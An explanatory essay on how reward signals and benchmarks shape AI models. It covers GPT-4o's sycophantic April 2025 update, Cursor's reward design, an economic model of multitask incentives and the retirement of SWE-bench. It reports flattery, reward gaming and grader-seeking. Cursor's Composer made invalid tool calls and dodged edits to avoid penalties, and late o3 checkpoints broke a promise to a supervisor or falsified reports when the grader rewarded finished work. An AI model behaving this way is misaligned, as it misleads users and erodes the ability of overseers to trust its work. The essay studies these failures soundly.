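On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' approval, and it flattered them. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts a model for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model.

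The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts half as much as quality, training favours the honest answer, by 10 to 9.5. If the two count equally, training favours the flattering answer, by 14 to 12.

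The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called its explanation of this behaviour an early assessment and gave no results from removing the update's changes one at a time. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Why the tests missed it

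OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

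The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The new reward signal encouraged the same kinds of reactions, so the test was unlikely to show that the signal was misleading. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had won votes earlier that month by appealing to similar reactions.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B test results look good. It said it would give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand.

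OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when bad advice has quick consequences, but a user whose bad plan takes two years to fail may stay satisfied for most of that time.

GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot's code completions, which suggest code as a programmer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. It found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub then also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

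An early version of the new training had the opposite fault. It favoured long completions and filled them with unnecessary comments, so GitHub penalised the comments. Programmers accepted the finished model's suggestions at a 12% higher rate, and they accepted and retained 20% more characters. GitHub could correct both mistakes because it could see which code programmers kept. OpenAI has no comparable record of what happens after someone follows ChatGPT's advice.

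### Rewarding one task among several

Economists studied this kind of problem long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Both effects are possible, and the balance depends on how the tasks compete for the teacher's effort.

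A simple version of their model has two tasks. A laboratory puts effort a into benchmark scores and effort b into something buyers find harder to compare, such as steadiness over long sessions. Effort here means researchers' time, computing power and training examples. The total cost is

cost = (a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b

where g is the degree to which the two efforts compete. If g is positive, more work on one makes the other more expensive. If the laboratory earns r for each unit of a and s for each unit of b, it increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

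a + g·b = r

b + g·a = s

Solving the two equations gives

a = (r − g·s)/(1 − g²)

b = (s − g·r)/(1 − g²)

The table shows what happens when the reward for a rises from 1 to 1.5 while the reward for b stays at 1.

| | a and b when r = 1 | a and b when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete, g = 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| Efforts are independent, g = 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Efforts help each other, g = −0.5 | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

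With g at 0.5, the higher reward for benchmarks doubles the effort on them and halves the effort on steadiness, even though the reward for steadiness is unchanged. At a benchmark reward of 2, the laboratory would stop working on steadiness.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task when it can't measure the other. In this example, suppose each unit of a and b is worth 1 to the employer, it can measure a perfectly, and the worker does some of b without pay. The best reward for a is then 1 − g, or 0.5, because paying the full value would draw too much effort away from b. By this reasoning, buyers who can see only benchmark scores should give those scores less weight than the tested ability is worth to them.

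### When capability improves everything

The model's main prediction fails if the same work improves both benchmark scores and steadiness. An AI model that reasons better may score higher on a benchmark and also detect its own mistakes during a long session. In that case g is zero or negative, and a higher reward for benchmark scores does not reduce steadiness.

GPT-6 Astra's gains in both speed and score at operating a computer fit this description, as does Claude Fable 5.2's lead on AA-Omniscience both with and without the penalty for wrong answers. Other pairs of goals seem to compete, such as high accuracy scores and willingness to abstain, or refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. A single value of g can't describe all of these pairs, and laboratories don't publish the figures on effort needed to estimate g.

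Year-on-year improvement in a quality doesn't prove that laboratories give it enough attention. Suppose better chips and methods halve the cost of all this work. With g at 0.5 and rewards of 1.5 and 1, a rises to 2.67 and b returns to 0.67, its level before the reward for benchmarks went up. Equal rewards of 1 would have produced 1.33 of each, so buyers would get half the steadiness they could have had, even though they would see no decline.

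### Training for cost

Developers rarely explain in detail what they train for. Some have published goals or rewards that match buyers' concerns, but these statements are easy to overinterpret.

| Developer | Documented choice | What would still be an inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained GPT-5.6 to use tokens more efficiently | That customers' complaints about bills caused the change |
| OpenAI | Sells GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, at different prices | That it chose different training rewards for each |
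| Cursor | Rewarded Composer 2.5 for brevity as well as success | That users wait less for a finished task |
| Anthropic | Promotes Fable 5 with a customer's private benchmark | That it trains models to do well on that benchmark |

OpenAI made the clearest statement about cost in its scorecard for finance chiefs, where it wrote that it had trained GPT-5.6 "to get more useful work from every token". It did not explain how, or what it gave up in the process. Still, Artificial Analysis' cost figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with that goal. Fable 5.1's heavier token use at maximum effort shows that not all laboratories have moved in the same direction.

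Selling a family of models can reduce the competition between goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. OpenAI's family divides work by price and difficulty instead, but the benefit is similar. Luna can be fast and cheap without having to solve the hardest problems, which OpenAI leaves to Sol. None of the three models is designed for buyers who mainly want a model that rarely invents facts, so a bank with that priority gains little from the division.

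### Cursor's training on user behaviour

Cursor goes further than most companies in training on what users do. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

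0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This works like a penalty for wrong answers, applied to code suggestions. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both versions had the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but the new model interrupted users less often. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. A benchmark that counted only correct suggestions would have shown almost no improvement.

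Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Most coding models train in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer quite well but not the person using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training on users' responses instead. Cursor collects responses to the current version, uses them to adjust the model, and checks that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests. It can release a new version about every five hours.

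In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and latency fell by 10.3%. Both signs of quality improved along with speed, as the economic model predicts when effort on one goal also helps the other. The quality gains are small, and Cursor did not report how many users took part.

Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward after its monitoring showed a sharp drop in edits.

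Jackson and his co-authors argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who want to finish their work will object. That is plausible for a coding agent that stops writing code. But Cursor says its own monitoring caught the second trick, and the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. GPT-4o's users did eventually object to its flattery, but only after the thumbs data and the A/B test results had been favorable.

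### The retirement of SWE-bench

A benchmark becomes less useful as models learn from the material in it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model's fix for each one must pass tests the model can't see. Scores on it were a standard part of release announcements, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting them and urged other developers to do the same.

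OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If no model could solve the faulty problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so a buyer could learn very little from a lead of a point or two this close to the limit.

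Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, so this does not show that any laboratory trained on the test deliberately. Whether or not it was deliberate, the score buyers see partly reflects memorization.

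OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026 (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

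Nine days after withdrawing its advice, OpenAI featured another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, in its scorecard. DeepSWE tests whether agents can add features to software. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as the closest in intent to SWE-bench of three new tests that could replace that benchmark. OpenAI still led with a coding score but this time included a cost estimate.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic explanation for this cycle. They write a model's score as

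score = quality + bias + noise/B

where B is the benchmark's validity. If B halves, the variance of the noise term becomes four times as large. A question contributes most to B when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, so old questions lose value as models improve. Questions that models have seen in training lose value too. Replacing them requires increasingly scarce experts, and the company that pays for this work receives only part of the benefit, since everyone can use the scores. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private producers invest too little in good benchmarks.

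### A buyer's own benchmark

A large buyer has a stronger reason to pay for a good test because it can use the results in its own product. Cursor buys models from the main laboratories and also builds its own. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's staff noticed that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, so they built CursorBench. One of its tasks consists of an error report and the word "fix".

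Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor builds CursorBench tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, so each task has a realistic question and a known solution. Many tasks come from the company's private code, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. Cursor replaces the set every few months and compares its scores with measures from live use. It reports that CursorBench's model rankings match its users' more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do.

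The public leaderboard lists average cost, tokens and steps per task alongside correctness, and Epoch AI, a research group, republishes the results. At least one test that laboratories watch therefore now includes measures that buyers use.

Cursor's product supports every major model, so Anthropic calls the company "an unusually neutral judge", but Cursor also sells its own model, Composer, and checks new versions on CursorBench before releasing them. Composer 2.5 ranks higher on CursorBench than on independent benchmarks, which could mean that Cursor's test is more realistic or that Cursor has fitted its model to the test. The tasks come from Cursor's own engineers, whose work may have little in common with an insurer's.

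### Models that follow the grader

In the economic model, the laboratory decides how to divide its effort. An AI model can also learn during training to pursue whatever earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different stages of training. The researchers were from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research. All four checkpoints came from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, so none was the version of o3 that customers used.

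A model that serves users and one that serves its grader, the automated program that scores its work, behave alike when both want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
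2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results. If the style changed with the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

Later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on two of the other evaluations. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

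In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished work and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished work | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
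| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had a rate close to 87% before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise most of the time, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on what the model believes the test rewards.

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. The study shows that this training run increased the tendency, but it does not show how much of the tendency remains after safety training or how common it is in products on sale.

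The finding matters for any plan to train on buyers' measures. If a developer rewards a support agent for every conversation that ends without a transfer to staff, the agent might learn to solve more problems or to discourage customers from asking for a person. Both would raise the score, so the reward would not steer a model that follows its grader toward solving problems.

### Whether paying customers correct the training

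One view is that the market will fix most of these problems. Customers pay for finished work, so a laboratory that trains only for benchmarks should lose them to one that doesn't. In the two-task model, if buyers raise the reward for steadiness to 1.5 as well, effort on both tasks rises to 1, compared with 0.67 when both rewards were 1. OpenAI's work on token efficiency and Cursor's latency improvements fit this view. Complaints also had an effect, since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days and Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher effort setting.

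The opposing view is that customers' reactions are just another imperfect measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to the AI model itself. It proves that if a model has limited resources and its evaluators can't measure every quality that matters, training shifts effort away from the unmeasured qualities. If the raters give pleasing answers more weight than the developer would, training produces flattery.

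Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If every tool and every pair needs a test, ten tools need 55 tests (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and forty tools need 820 (40 for the tools and 780 for the pairs). A developer that writes five tests per tool would cover 50 of the 55 with ten tools, but only 200 of the 820 with forty.

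Their proof shows the direction of the shift but not its size, and it doesn't cover cases where one improvement helps every quality at once. A buyer can also check the outcome of a whole task, such as whether the right customer received the right refund, without testing each pair of tools. Outcome measures are therefore more useful than the number of pairs suggests, although they don't show which step went wrong.

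The cases here support the first view when customers notice a fault quickly and know what caused it. A programmer sees a slow response at once and usually finds out soon whether the code runs. The cases support the second view when a bad answer is pleasant to receive or its harm appears later, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Competition should therefore improve speed and price sooner than it reduces errors that customers don't notice, but this is an inference from a few incidents. No laboratory has published how it divides its training effort between these goals.

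The retailer faces the same choice when it decides how to score its support agent. If it uses customers' ratings at the end of a chat, an agent that promises refunds against the shop's policy will score very well. Checking a week later whether the refund was valid and whether the customer had to write again would catch this, but it would still count a customer who gave up in frustration as a success.
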